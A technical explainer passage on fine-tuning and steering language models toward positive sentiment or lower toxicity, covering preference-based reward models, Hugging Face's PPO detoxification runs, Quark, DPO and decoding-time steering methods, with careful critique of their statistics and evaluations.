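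*IDRF* (2026), which presents a training method for another type of text model, warns that people could misuse this kind of steering to produce deceptive reviews at scale. Its own sentiment experiment is only a test of whether a method exploits flaws in the reward.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

Most kinds of text don't come with labels the way movie reviews do. Ziegler and colleagues wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a positive and happy way, so they had people judge the model's output. A labeller read an excerpt and four continuations and picked the best continuation.

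They had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model improved. Many scores were 7 or 8, so careless workers could pass the quality checks by giving those numbers. Choosing among four continuations doesn't require a common scale, and labellers compare more continuations for each excerpt they read than if they chose between two.

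The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for excerpt x and continuation y. Training minimises

loss = −average of log( e^(r(x, y_b)) / Σ e^(r(x, y_i)) ),

where y_b is the continuation the labeller chose and the sum runs over all four. (The paper prints this without the minus sign.) The fraction is the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. Suppose it scores four continuations of "This movie was really" as follows.

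| Continuation | Score r | e^r | Probability of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fun to watch" | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.46 |
| "great" | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.28 |
| "long" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| "bad" | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

If the labeller picks "fun to watch", the loss is −log 0.46, or 0.79. If the labeller picks "long", the loss is 1.79, and training raises the score of "long" and lowers the other three. Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change the loss, so the labeller's choices alone can't determine a zero point. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalised the scores afterwards.

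They trained the reward model in a single pass over the 5,000 choices to avoid overfitting. In batches of eight, that makes 625 updates. The reward model then scored 2 million continuations during PPO, or 400 for each human choice. They also tried sharing one network between the policy and the reward model, but the policy has so much more training data that they couldn't keep both good without overfitting the reward model.

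### Simulated labellers first

Before using human judges, Ziegler and colleagues tested the procedure with their Amazon review classifier as a mock labeller, which always picked the continuation with the highest score. This let them compare training the smallest GPT-2 with the classifier's score as the reward against training it with a reward model trained on the mock labeller's choices but not on the scores.

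With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the model did nearly as well as with direct access to the score. Early in training, it sometimes improved faster with the learned reward. In principle, then, replacing a score with choices loses little. But people are much less reliable than the mock labeller, because they contradict themselves and get tired.

Newer work makes the simulation more realistic. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) has a version of Google's Gemma continue IMDB reviews and uses a sentiment classifier as the labeller, but adds random noise to the scores before each choice. It also rescales the classifier's probability so that positive scores mean acceptable text and negative scores mean unacceptable text, a natural zero point that an ordinary choice among texts can't provide. The paper's reward model learned from 10,000 such comparisons. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*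 (2026) uses GPT-2 Large on the same reviews to study which comparisons are most worth collecting, choosing from 1,000 candidates.

### Results with human labellers

For the human experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, after further training on BookCorpus. The company Scale AI supplied the labellers. Their instructions were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative even if it expressed a positive attitude. A second task, with its own labels, rewarded vivid physical description.

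Each comparison between two models used 1,024 excerpts. For each excerpt, three labellers saw two continuations from each model and chose the best of the four. A model won the excerpt if at least two labellers chose one of its continuations.

| Model → compared with | Sentiment | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 choices → untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| 5,000 choices → model trained on the Amazon classifier | 77% | |
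| 5,000 choices → 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 choices, untuned model's text only → 5,000 choices collected during training | 50% | 48% |

The last two rows suggest that a small labelling budget may be enough. Results barely improved with four times as many choices, or with new choices collected as the policy changed, which requires labellers to stay available throughout the run.

The human experiment did well with only 5,000 choices, while the mock experiment needed at least 20,000, partly because the two had different standards for success. The mock run had to come close to the highest score that direct training could reach on an exact function, whereas the human run only had to produce text that people preferred. The human experiments also used a larger model. In addition, language models learn a good deal about sentiment in pretraining, so a reward model that starts from one has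 little left to learn.

In 2023, Hugging Face rebuilt the training program and obtained nearly the same learning curves for both tasks, although part of OpenAI's data was lost and they had to substitute similar data. The main obstacle was a small difference in how two software libraries implement Adam, the method that turns gradients into weight changes. The newer library's version made the first updates much larger. In an early comparison, the largest increase in any token's probability was 81%, compared with 23% in the original. Small GPT-2 still trained successfully, but with GPT-2 XL the KL spiked, reaching 17.5 nats in one sentiment run that had a target of 6. The reproduction supports the training results but not the human preference results, which would need new judgements to confirm.

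### How to read the 77%

The comparison between human choices and the Amazon classifier is the most interesting result here because it seems to show that people are a better source of reward than a ready-made classifier. With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error is only about 1.3 percentage points. A larger uncertainty is how much the result would change if both models were retrained. Ziegler and colleagues had no estimate of this, so they give no error bars for their human evaluations.

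Majority voting makes the margin look somewhat wider than it would with a single labeller. If three labellers judge independently and each prefers the same model 69% of the time, that model wins the vote 77% of the time. By the same calculation, the 88% win rate against the untuned model corresponds to about 78% for one labeller.

The labellers also disagreed a lot. Two labellers shown the same four continuations picked the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time, and an author agreed with a labeller 44% of the time. Labellers would agree 38% of the time if each picked the same favourite 56% of the time and otherwise chose at random among the other three.

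Low agreement among the labellers weakens the 77% win rate less than it may seem, because random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50% and so can shrink a real difference but not create one. Agreement was also checked on excerpts with four continuations from the same untuned model, which are often about equally cheerful and therefore hard to rank. Low agreement matters more for training, because a reward model can learn only the preferences that the labellers share.

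A bigger problem is that the Amazon classifier learned from product reviews, but the policy was continuing novels. Happy scenes in fiction rarely contain the kind of sentence that goes with a five-star rating. In one published sample, where a character named Ailia faces a man named Gunnar, the classifier-trained model has someone declare, "I love this. I love this whole room," which sounds like a satisfied customer's review. A classifier trained on passages of fiction might have done much better. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 77% result is due to human judgement and how much to judging the right kind of text.

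The human-trained model also had the advantage of being tested by the standard it was trained on, because Scale's labellers supplied both the training choices and the final verdicts. OpenAI acknowledges this when it announces the 88%. The labellers were told to reject sexual or offensive text, for instance, but the Amazon classifier was never given that rule. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that the policy fits the labellers' judgements but not that those judgements capture what matters. A policy can also learn habits that happen to appeal to one group of labellers.

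The samples may show such a habit. For each of three randomly chosen excerpts, the paper prints three continuations from each model. Someone smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of the human-trained model's nine continuations, two of the classifier-trained model's, and none of the untuned model's. Nine samples per model are too few to measure how often each model does this, but the pattern would be easy for labellers to miss because they judged one excerpt at a time, and a smile is a good way to make any single scene happier. A fairer test would use labellers who had no part in the training and show them many continuations by the same model together.

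## A worked run for lower toxicity

Hugging Face's detoxification example goes back to a ready-made classifier as the source of the reward. It runs the same loop as the movie-review example on three open models: GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The steps are:

1. Keep the openings in RealToxicityPrompts that have a toxicity score above 0.3 and discard the rest.
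2. Cut each opening to between 10 and 15 tokens.
3. Have the policy add about 30 tokens.
4. Score the text with a hate-speech classifier, a version of the RoBERTa network, and use its raw logit for "neutral" as the reward.
5. Update the policy with PPO.

One of the dataset's prompts describes a Bronx police officer accused of lying in court. It has a toxicity score of 0.165, so the filter discards it.

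Hugging Face also tried openings of 5 to 8 and 15 to 20 tokens. Training converged equally well with both, but the model tended to produce more toxic text with the longer openings, so 10 to 15 tokens was a compromise. The dataset's prompts are already about that long on average, so many need little or no cutting.

The example dates from early 2023 and no longer comes with TRL. *Remove obsolete research_projects directory*, by behroozazarkhalili and Gallouédec, deleted both the explanation and the scripts, so anyone who wants to repeat the run needs an old version of the library.

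### Why the training prompts are toxic

A policy that rarely writes abusive text learns little about avoiding it. On part of RealToxicityPrompts, the RoBERTa classifier gave four small untuned models mean toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020. Hugging Face chose the small GPT-Neo because it scored highest. If a toxic continuation scores about 0.9 and a harmless one about 0, a mean of 0.02 corresponds to one toxic continuation in 45, or five or six in a batch of 256. The other 250 or so differ mainly in how confidently the classifier rates them as neutral, and much of that variation is noise.

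The run therefore needs prompts that elicit toxic text. Gehman and colleagues' worst-of-25 figures for GPT-2 imply roughly three times as many toxic continuations after a toxic prompt as after a harmless one, assuming all prompts of the same kind are equally likely to produce them.

The filter also excludes from training most of the harmless prompts that lead to abuse, because they fall below the 0.3 threshold. Abuse after a harmless prompt is arguably the worse failure, since the user did nothing to invite it. The policy may still improve on these prompts because it uses the same weights for every prompt, but Hugging Face didn't test this.

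A less obvious gap is that the program calculates the KL penalty only on continuations of the training prompts, so nothing directly limits how far the policy drifts when it continues a recipe or a news report. A run on toxic prompts alone could make the model worse at ordinary text without affecting the KL curve. Mixing in some harmless prompts would extend the penalty to ordinary text, but it would also weaken the signal from each batch.

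The prompts and the reward also use different definitions of toxicity. The prompts' scores come from Perspective API and cover rudeness in general. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the RoBERTa classifier's "hate" class means abuse aimed at characteristics of a group, such as religion or gender. Applied strictly, that definition would not penalize a policy for swearing or insulting individuals, but the classifier gives "he is a douchebag" a hate probability of 0.86.

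### Fitting GPT-J on one graphics card

Hugging Face wanted to train GPT-J on a single card with 40 GB of memory. The model's 6 billion weights take up 24 GB in the usual 32-bit format, and PPO needs both a policy and a reference model. Training also has to store a gradient and Adam's two running averages for every trained weight.

Two measures reduced the total. The first was using bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that halves the memory for each weight. The second was sharing the lower layers between the policy and the reference model. Because the reference model must stay fixed, the shared layers are frozen, and training changes only the policy's upper layers.

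Hugging Face's code sample shares four layers, but the GPT-J run has "20shdl" in its name, presumably for 20 shared layers. *GPT-J 6B*, the model's description, lists 28 layers. The table gives approximate memory use in gigabytes and treats everything outside the shared layers as trainable. It leaves out the reward classifier and the temporary results of each calculation.

| | 32-bit | bfloat16 | bfloat16, 20 layers shared |
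|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Reference model's own layers | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Gradients | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Adam's averages | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Total | 121 | 61 | 28 |

So bfloat16 alone isn't enough, and sharing four layers wouldn't be either. Sharing 20 layers makes the run fit in memory but leaves only about a third of the weights trainable. Hugging Face also mentions gradient checkpointing, which recalculates temporary results instead of storing them and makes training about 20% slower.

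Hugging Face trained GPT-J in pure bfloat16, so some of the model's updates may have been lost to rounding. A bfloat16 number has only two or three significant digits, and near 0.005, neighbouring values are about 0.00003 apart. Adam's steps are usually no larger than the learning rate, which was 0.000014 in the movie-review run. A step of that size would leave a weight of 0.005 unchanged, because the result rounds back to the old value. Mixed-precision training avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates.

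With a higher learning rate, fewer updates would be lost to rounding, but Hugging Face found that the largest models were hard to train and easily collapsed when the rate was too high. It used a different rate for each model.

Hugging Face reported that training was smoother and test-set results were better with larger mini-batches. A mini-batch is the part of a batch used for one gradient step, and a larger one is expected to help because it averages out more noise. Hugging Face therefore compared training runs on the test set, and the three models it released were its best. If it picked them by their test scores, the published results are somewhat inflated, because the best of several noisy results is usually due partly to luck.

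GPT-J's reward curve converged only slightly above its starting point. Hugging Face attributes this to the original model not having been trained to be toxic. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-Neo wasn't trained to be toxic either. Hugging Face also suggests larger mini-batches and fewer shared layers, which both seem more promising.

### The test on Wikipedia comments

Hugging Face tested each model on 400 Wikipedia comments that human labellers had marked as toxic. The model continued each comment by 30 tokens, and a classifier scored the continuation. The comments come from a different source than the training prompts and can be much longer, so the test measures whether the change carries over to other text.

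The standard deviations that Hugging Face published make it possible to work out how much of each fall could be chance. If the two sets of 400 scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between their means is

√((s₁² + s₂²) / 400),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after training. For the small GPT-Neo these are 0.300 and 0.251, which gives a standard error of 0.020.

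| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Fall | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.019 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.9 |

The fall in the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score is very unlikely to be chance. The score fell by about half, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 0.06 to 0.13. The small model's score probably fell too, but the interval is 0.01 to 0.09, so the true effect could be tiny. For GPT-J, the interval is −0.02 to 0.06. If training had no effect, more than a third of such tests would still show a difference at least this large in either direction.

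Toxicity fell less for GPT-J than for the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The gap is 2.8 standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is not evidence that larger models are harder to detoxify, because GPT-J also had most of its layers frozen. Each row also comes from a single trained model, and the standard errors don't cover how much results might vary between runs with the same settings.

The assumption of independence is also not quite right. younesbelkada (2023), in *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, published a script for this test that gives every model the same comments in the same order. Some comments provoke more abuse than others from any model, and comparing the two scores for each comment would remove that variation. With a correlation r between the paired scores, the standard error becomes

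√((s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂) / 400).

For GPT-J, r would have to be almost 0.8 for the fall to reach two standard errors. That would be surprising for two separate random continuations of a comment. However, the script sets the random seed, so a tuned model that had barely changed might often repeat the original model's words exactly, which would raise r. Calculating r would require the scores for each comment, but the script saves only the means and standard deviations.

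None of the published results measures fluency, so a model that answered every comment with a string of commas would probably have scored as the least toxic. Hugging Face recommends comparing the fairness and diversity of the tuned models' text before using the models, because toxicity classifiers have known biases.

### The classifier behind the test scores

The test may have used the same classifier as the reward. Hugging Face's *Toxicity detection measurement*, the standard tool for this purpose, does so by default. It loads the same RoBERTa model and returns the probability of "hate", which is nearly the opposite of the reward. A fall in that score would show only that PPO had raised the reward on new prompts, which is the same weakness as in Wu and colleagues' results with Perspective API.

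But the published script uses a Danish classifier, DaNLP/da-electra-hatespeech-detection, instead of the default. DaNLP's *Hate Speech Detection* describes it as trained on Facebook comments to detect "offensive" text, meaning text with profanity or insults.

The published numbers very likely come from the Danish model, since its use in the script doesn't look like a one-line slip. The script loads ybelkada's *toxicity*, an edited copy of the standard tool, *Toxicity detection measurement*. The edited copy looks for the label "offensive", where the original looks for "hate". RoBERTa has no "offensive" label, so the edited tool would stop with an error if someone ran it with RoBERTa and the default settings. The script also appeared on 22 February 2023, the day ybelkada's *gpt-j-6b-detox* (2023) went online. The choice of the Danish model may simply have come from the tool's documentation,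 which uses it to show how to load a custom classifier.

The same documentation shows how poorly it can do on English.

| Sentence | RoBERTa (English) | Danish model |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish model barely distinguishes the insult from the neutral sentence. But it must respond to something in English text, because a mean of 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.30 is possible only if some scores are above 0.7. Perhaps it recognises the English swear words that Danes use on Facebook, in which case the test mostly measured swearing.

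So the test avoids grading a policy with its own reward, but the replacement classifier is a poor measure of what the run was meant to reduce. The fall for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is some evidence of a real effect, because a quite different classifier also detected the change in the text. But the size of the fall doesn't show that English toxicity halved. The score of 0.188 before training also can't be compared with the 0.02 that RoBERTa gave the small GPT-Neo on RealToxicityPrompts, because both the prompts and the classifier changed.

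Fixing the test would take little work. One could regenerate the continuations, score them with an English classifier that was not used in training, and have people read a few hundred of them.

### The same reward on an instruction-following model

Many people first meet this technique in a course exercise that detoxifies FLAN-T5, a Google model trained to follow written instructions. The model summarises everyday conversations, and the same RoBERTa classifier supplies the reward. Fernando (2023) works through the exercise and prints all the output in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries*.

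Unlike the GPT-J run, the exercise limits memory use with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. It trains only 3.5 million of the model's 251 million weights (1.4%), so the gradients and Adam's averages take up almost no memory.

Training lasted for ten batches of 16 summaries, less than 1% of the text in the movie-review run. The mean toxicity score on 11 test conversations rose from 0.030 to 0.043. With so few conversations, the standard error is about 0.022, so the rise doesn't show whether training helped or hurt. In a separate comparison on 20 conversations, the reward went up for eight and down for twelve.

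A longer run would have had little toxicity to remove, because the conversations are about luggage, hats and flight bookings, and the untuned model's summaries are already harmless. The exercise doesn't select toxic prompts, a step Hugging Face considered essential. It also scores the conversation and the summary together, so much of each score depends on text that the policy can't change. The test uses the reward classifier, so even a large fall in measured toxicity would have had the weakness described above.

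The printed output also shows two faults in the training. One is that the training program always takes the first entry in the classifier tool's output as the "not hate" logit, but the tool lists the higher-scoring class first. For the sentence "#Person 1# tells Tommy that the movie was terrible, dumb and stupid", the logits are 0.37 for "hate" and −0.69 for "not hate", so the program would give a reward of 0.37, and a more hateful sentence would get a higher one. This probably did little damage here because the classifier rated so few summaries as hateful. On Hugging Face's toxic prompts, the same code would have trained the model to be abusive.

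The other fault is that the KL divergence was 29 nats in the first batch. It should have been close to zero, because the policy had not yet changed. Dropout in the policy is one possible cause. At TRL's default β of 0.2, a divergence of 29 nats subtracts almost 6 from a reward that was usually between 1 and 3. PPO was probably responding mostly to noise in the penalty during this run.

Unlike an open-ended continuation, a summary has to be accurate, so it may need to report that someone called a film dumb and stupid. The classifier gives the sentence about Tommy a toxicity score of 0.74, while a milder version, in which the speaker "didn't like the movie", gets 0.004. With enough training, the policy would learn to write the milder version even when it leaves out the point of the conversation, and only the KL penalty would discourage this. This kind of run needs a second reward for accuracy,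 or at least a check that the summaries still match what people said.

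## Other methods that use the same score

Methods other than PPO can also use a classifier's score to make text less toxic or more positive. Some train the model differently, and others leave the model unchanged and steer its output during generation. Most of the direct comparisons with PPO used GPT-2 and date from 2022 and 2023. They are outdated for current models, but they still show most clearly how the methods differ.

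### The usual measures

Most toxicity results follow a test that *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) adapted from Gehman and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average maximum toxicity | Take the highest Perspective score among the 25, then average over prompts | Whether the other 24 are toxic |
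| Toxicity probability | Count the prompts where at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more | How toxic the text is, and how often |
| Perplexity | Measure how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL | Relevance; dull or repetitive text can do well |
| Distinct n-grams | Count the different runs of n words and divide by the length of the text | Sense; random words do well |
| Paired human judgement | Show raters one continuation from each model and ask which is less toxic, more fluent or more on topic | Rare failures |

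Both toxicity measures rise with the number of samples, so figures based on 25 continuations can't be compared with Wu and colleagues' figures based on four. For untuned GPT-2 Large, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 52%. If every prompt were equally risky, each continuation would have a 2.9% chance of being toxic, because 1 − 0.971^25 = 0.52.

A few degenerate continuations can greatly raise average perplexity. PPLM, an early method, uses a classifier's gradients to adjust GPT-2's internal state. Its text had an average perplexity of 142 in a sentiment test, which Liu and colleagues traced to occasional degenerate continuations.

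Human judges don't share a classifier's quirks, but they read far less text. At a toxicity rate of 2.9%, a sample of 200 continuations contains about six toxic ones, so a comparison of that size mostly measures mild differences in tone.

### Quark: sorting and tagging

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced PPO's update with ordinary next-token training on text that carries a tag for how well it scored. This is still reinforcement learning, because the model learns from scores on its own samples, but it needs no value head, advantages or clipping. For toxicity, the steps are:

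1. GPT-2 Large continues 85,000 training prompts, and Perspective API scores the results.
2. The program sorts all the text collected so far by reward and divides it into five equal groups, called quantiles.
3. It puts a special token in front of each prompt to mark the quantile of its continuation. These five tokens are new vocabulary entries, and the model learns their meaning during training.
4. The model trains on the tagged text, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original.
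5. The model writes new continuations with the top tag in front of each prompt. The program adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

After training, the user puts the top tag in front of every prompt. If the same procedure were used on movie reviews, "a joy to watch" would usually follow the top tag and "a waste of time" would usually follow the bottom one. As better text enters the pool, text needs a higher score to reach the top fifth, so the top tag comes to stand for better text.

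Sorting by score gives the same order whether the score is a logit or a probability, but it discards the size of the differences between scores. If 3% of the continuations are toxic, they all land in the bottom fifth, and the top two fifths are treated as different even though both contain only harmless text.

Training on the bad text as well as the good helps keep Quark's output fluent and varied. When Lu and colleagues kept only the top quantile, the toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.014, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Removing the KL penalty instead had much less effect, with a toxicity probability of 0.031 and a perplexity of 13.3. In Ramamurthy and colleagues' PPO runs, removing the penalty changed the text drastically. Quark is probably less sensitive because next-token training on a large pool of sampled text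 already keeps the model close to what it used to write.

### How Quark and PPO compare

Lu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large with PPO on the same reward. For each row of the table, the last column gives the perplexity of untuned GPT-2 Large from the same paper as that row's perplexity.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Untuned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
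| None | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 25.5 |

DExperts and GeDi steer the model as it generates text. Lu and colleagues report perplexities (lower is more fluent) of 14.3 for PPO, 32.4 for DExperts and 60.0 for GeDi, but the last two aren't directly comparable with the first. Lu and colleagues copied them from Liu and colleagues, who evidently calculated perplexity differently, since untuned GPT-2 Large scored 25.5 in their test. Relative to the untuned model in the same paper, perplexity rose by 10% with Quark, 26% with PPO, 27% with DExperts and 136% with GeDi. These ratios are rough, but they suggest that DExperts reduces fluency about as much as PPO.

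The gap between PPO and Quark is about three standard errors with 10,000 prompts, so the two trained models do differ on this score. It is less certain that the methods differ, because Lu and colleagues lacked the resources for enough repeated runs to measure how much results vary from run to run. They also implemented the PPO baseline themselves. On prompts for short stories, which neither model had trained on, toxicity probability was 0.018 with Quark and 0.048 with PPO, compared with 0.610 for untuned GPT-2.

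Human judges saw less of a difference. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%, with no preference in the rest. On the story prompts, they favoured Quark's text in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

Judges also split 12% to 12% between Quark and DAPT, which is GPT-2 after further training on the least toxic 2% of its web documents. This tie is more surprising because DAPT's toxicity probability was 0.360, ten times Quark's. Quark was both trained and evaluated with Perspective API scores, so the automatic gap may be exaggerated. The human test was also too small to settle this, with at most 200 pairs per comparison. At DAPT's rate, only about four of its continuations would have been toxic.

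Liu and colleagues' sentiment test uses openings from web pages instead of movie reviews. The table shows the share of continuations that a classifier labels positive when each method is used to make them positive.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% |
| GeDi | 86% | 27% |
| DExperts | 94% | 36% |
| PPO | 94% | 43% |
| Quark | 95% | 47% |

The 0% is partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues chose the negative prompts. All 25 of GPT-2's continuations of each prompt had been negative, so a fresh sample would probably include some positive ones. Still, it is clearly hard to continue a negative opening positively, and every method failed more than half the time. PPO and Quark also had the advantage of training on the classifier that graded the test. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 15.2 with PPO and 14.5 with Quark. Human judges found Quark's text more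 positive than PPO's in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%.

### DPO: training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy therefore implies a reward, apart from the term with Z(x). This term is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. That is enough for learning from pairs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, the probability that a judge prefers y_w to y_l is the sigmoid σ of the difference between their rewards. Substituting the implied rewards gives the DPO loss:

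loss = −average of log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)) ).

Suppose a judge prefers "fun to watch" to "bad". At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "fun to watch" and halves that of "bad", the difference between the log ratios, multiplied by β = 0.1, is 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each pair's influence on training shrinks as the policy favours the preferred text more clearly. A simpler method that lacks this weighting, and only raises the probability of preferred text and lowers that of rejected text, produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

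Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on IMDB reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the ground truth:

1. They gave GPT-2 Large one pass of ordinary training on reviews. The smaller default models had written poor text, and the default rewards were somewhat inaccurate.
2. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings of 2 to 8 tokens.
3. The classifier ranked the four, which gives six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.
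4. They trained policies with DPO, PPO and simpler methods at several strengths, 22 runs in total.
5. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, beating both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with direct access to the classifier's score.

PPO with the true score had more information than DPO, so its lower result suggests poor optimisation. This fits evidence from Ziegler and colleagues and from Monteiro Paes and colleagues that PPO often stops well short of the best possible policy. The experiment measured only reward and KL, so it doesn't show that DPO writes better reviews. When people compared the two methods' summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

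DPO has two weaknesses when a classifier supplies the labels. A pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as one with 0.99 and 0.01. And because the classifier always ranks a given pair the same way, the loss keeps falling as the policy makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other, so β alone may not stop the policy from drifting away from the reference model. Tracking the KL divergence and stopping early if it grows too large can limit this drift.

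For toxicity, the training prompts also need to provoke some abuse, as with PPO, or most pairs will consist of two harmless texts.

### Steering the model as it writes

*GeDi* (2020) steers the main model with a smaller language model and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. The smaller model has learned to generate text of either class, such as toxic or non-toxic, depending on a label. At each step, GeDi takes the smaller model's token probabilities under both labels and uses Bayes' rule to compute, for each possible next token, the probability that the text with that token added would belong to the wanted class. It then multiplies the main model's probability for each token by a power of that class probability. Models trained only to generate text tend to be weak classifiers, so GeDi also trains the smaller model to tell the two classes apart.

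DExperts uses two guides, an "expert" that has trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" that has trained on unwanted text. The new probability of each token is proportional to

(main model's probability) × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α.

Suppose the main model gives "fun" and "bad" equal probability. The expert gives "fun" twice the probability that the anti-expert does, and "bad" half the probability. With α = 2, the setting for toxicity, the weight of "fun" is multiplied by 4 and that of "bad" by 1/4, so "fun" becomes 16 times as likely as "bad". The program considers only tokens that are already fairly likely under the main model, so the expert and anti-expert can't introduce strange words.

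The guides need little data or training time. Liu and colleagues used about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments with human labels, but about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to match GeDi. Training both sentiment guides took about six minutes in total, and they did as well as PPO on neutral prompts. The guides can also steer a model whose weights are private. With only the top 100 token probabilities from OpenAI's interface, DExperts cut the toxicity probability of the smallest GPT-3 from 0.515 to 0.111.

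Steering instead slows down every continuation. Untuned GPT-2 Large took 0.09 seconds to write 20 tokens, while DExperts took 0.19 to 0.33 seconds depending on the size of the guides, GeDi took 0.28 seconds, and PPLM took 25 seconds.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), or RAD, uses the reward model while generating text. The reward model, a small GPT-2, scores the text with each candidate token added, and RAD raises the probability of tokens that score well. Because the text is still unfinished at each step, the reward model is trained to predict the final score from every partial text. It reuses its earlier calculations, so it processes only the new token each time.

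### Recent methods

Perspective API has changed over the years, so old and new scores are not comparable. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* therefore reran several older methods on GPT-2 Large. The test used three continuations of each of the "challenging" prompts, at a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most probable token.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
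|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, medium strength | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.25 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

DExperts, which did better than GeDi in 2021, barely worked here. Another method, SASA, failed in the same way, which the paper attributes to the low temperature. When one token has almost all the probability, a modest adjustment doesn't change which token is chosen. This probably explains the DExperts result too. A steering method's ranking can therefore depend on the sampling temperature.

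TIDE, the paper's own method, makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, scores the resulting continuations with Perspective, and moves the prompt in the direction that lowers toxicity. It stops once the score falls below 0.5. The test counts Perspective scores above 0.5, so the toxicity probability of 0.003 is almost automatic. The average maximum toxicity is more informative, and on that measure TIDE only matches RAD, with somewhat lower perplexity. TIDE still did better than the alternatives at similar perplexity when a different classifier, Detoxify, graded the text. It takes up to 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 for RAD.

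Other recent work changes the model's activations as it generates text. The basic method finds the average difference between activations on toxic and non-toxic text, then shifts the activations away from the toxic side. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) computes the shift with a rule from control engineering and reports toxicity up to 8.2 times lower on Gemma 2 2B and 8.1 times lower on Llama 3 8B. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses similar examples to compute a separate shift for each input, because abuse takes many forms.

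A constant shift also affects harmless text. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates that apply the shift only where it is needed. At the same level of toxicity, gated steering preserved much more of Gemma 3 4B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With Qwen 3 1.7B, all the methods kept about the same score.

"Detoxification" has also come to include responding safely to harmful requests, which is a different problem from avoiding insults in a continuation. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests this. Its method compares the next-token predictions of different layers and suppresses the tokens that the "toxic" layers favour. On an uncensored Llama 2 7B, it raised the average rate of safe responses from 36% to 51%, less than the 56% from DPO or the 72% from ordinary training on safe answers. Adding DSCD to the ordinary training raised the rate to about 75%, so steering can be used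 with training as well as instead of it.

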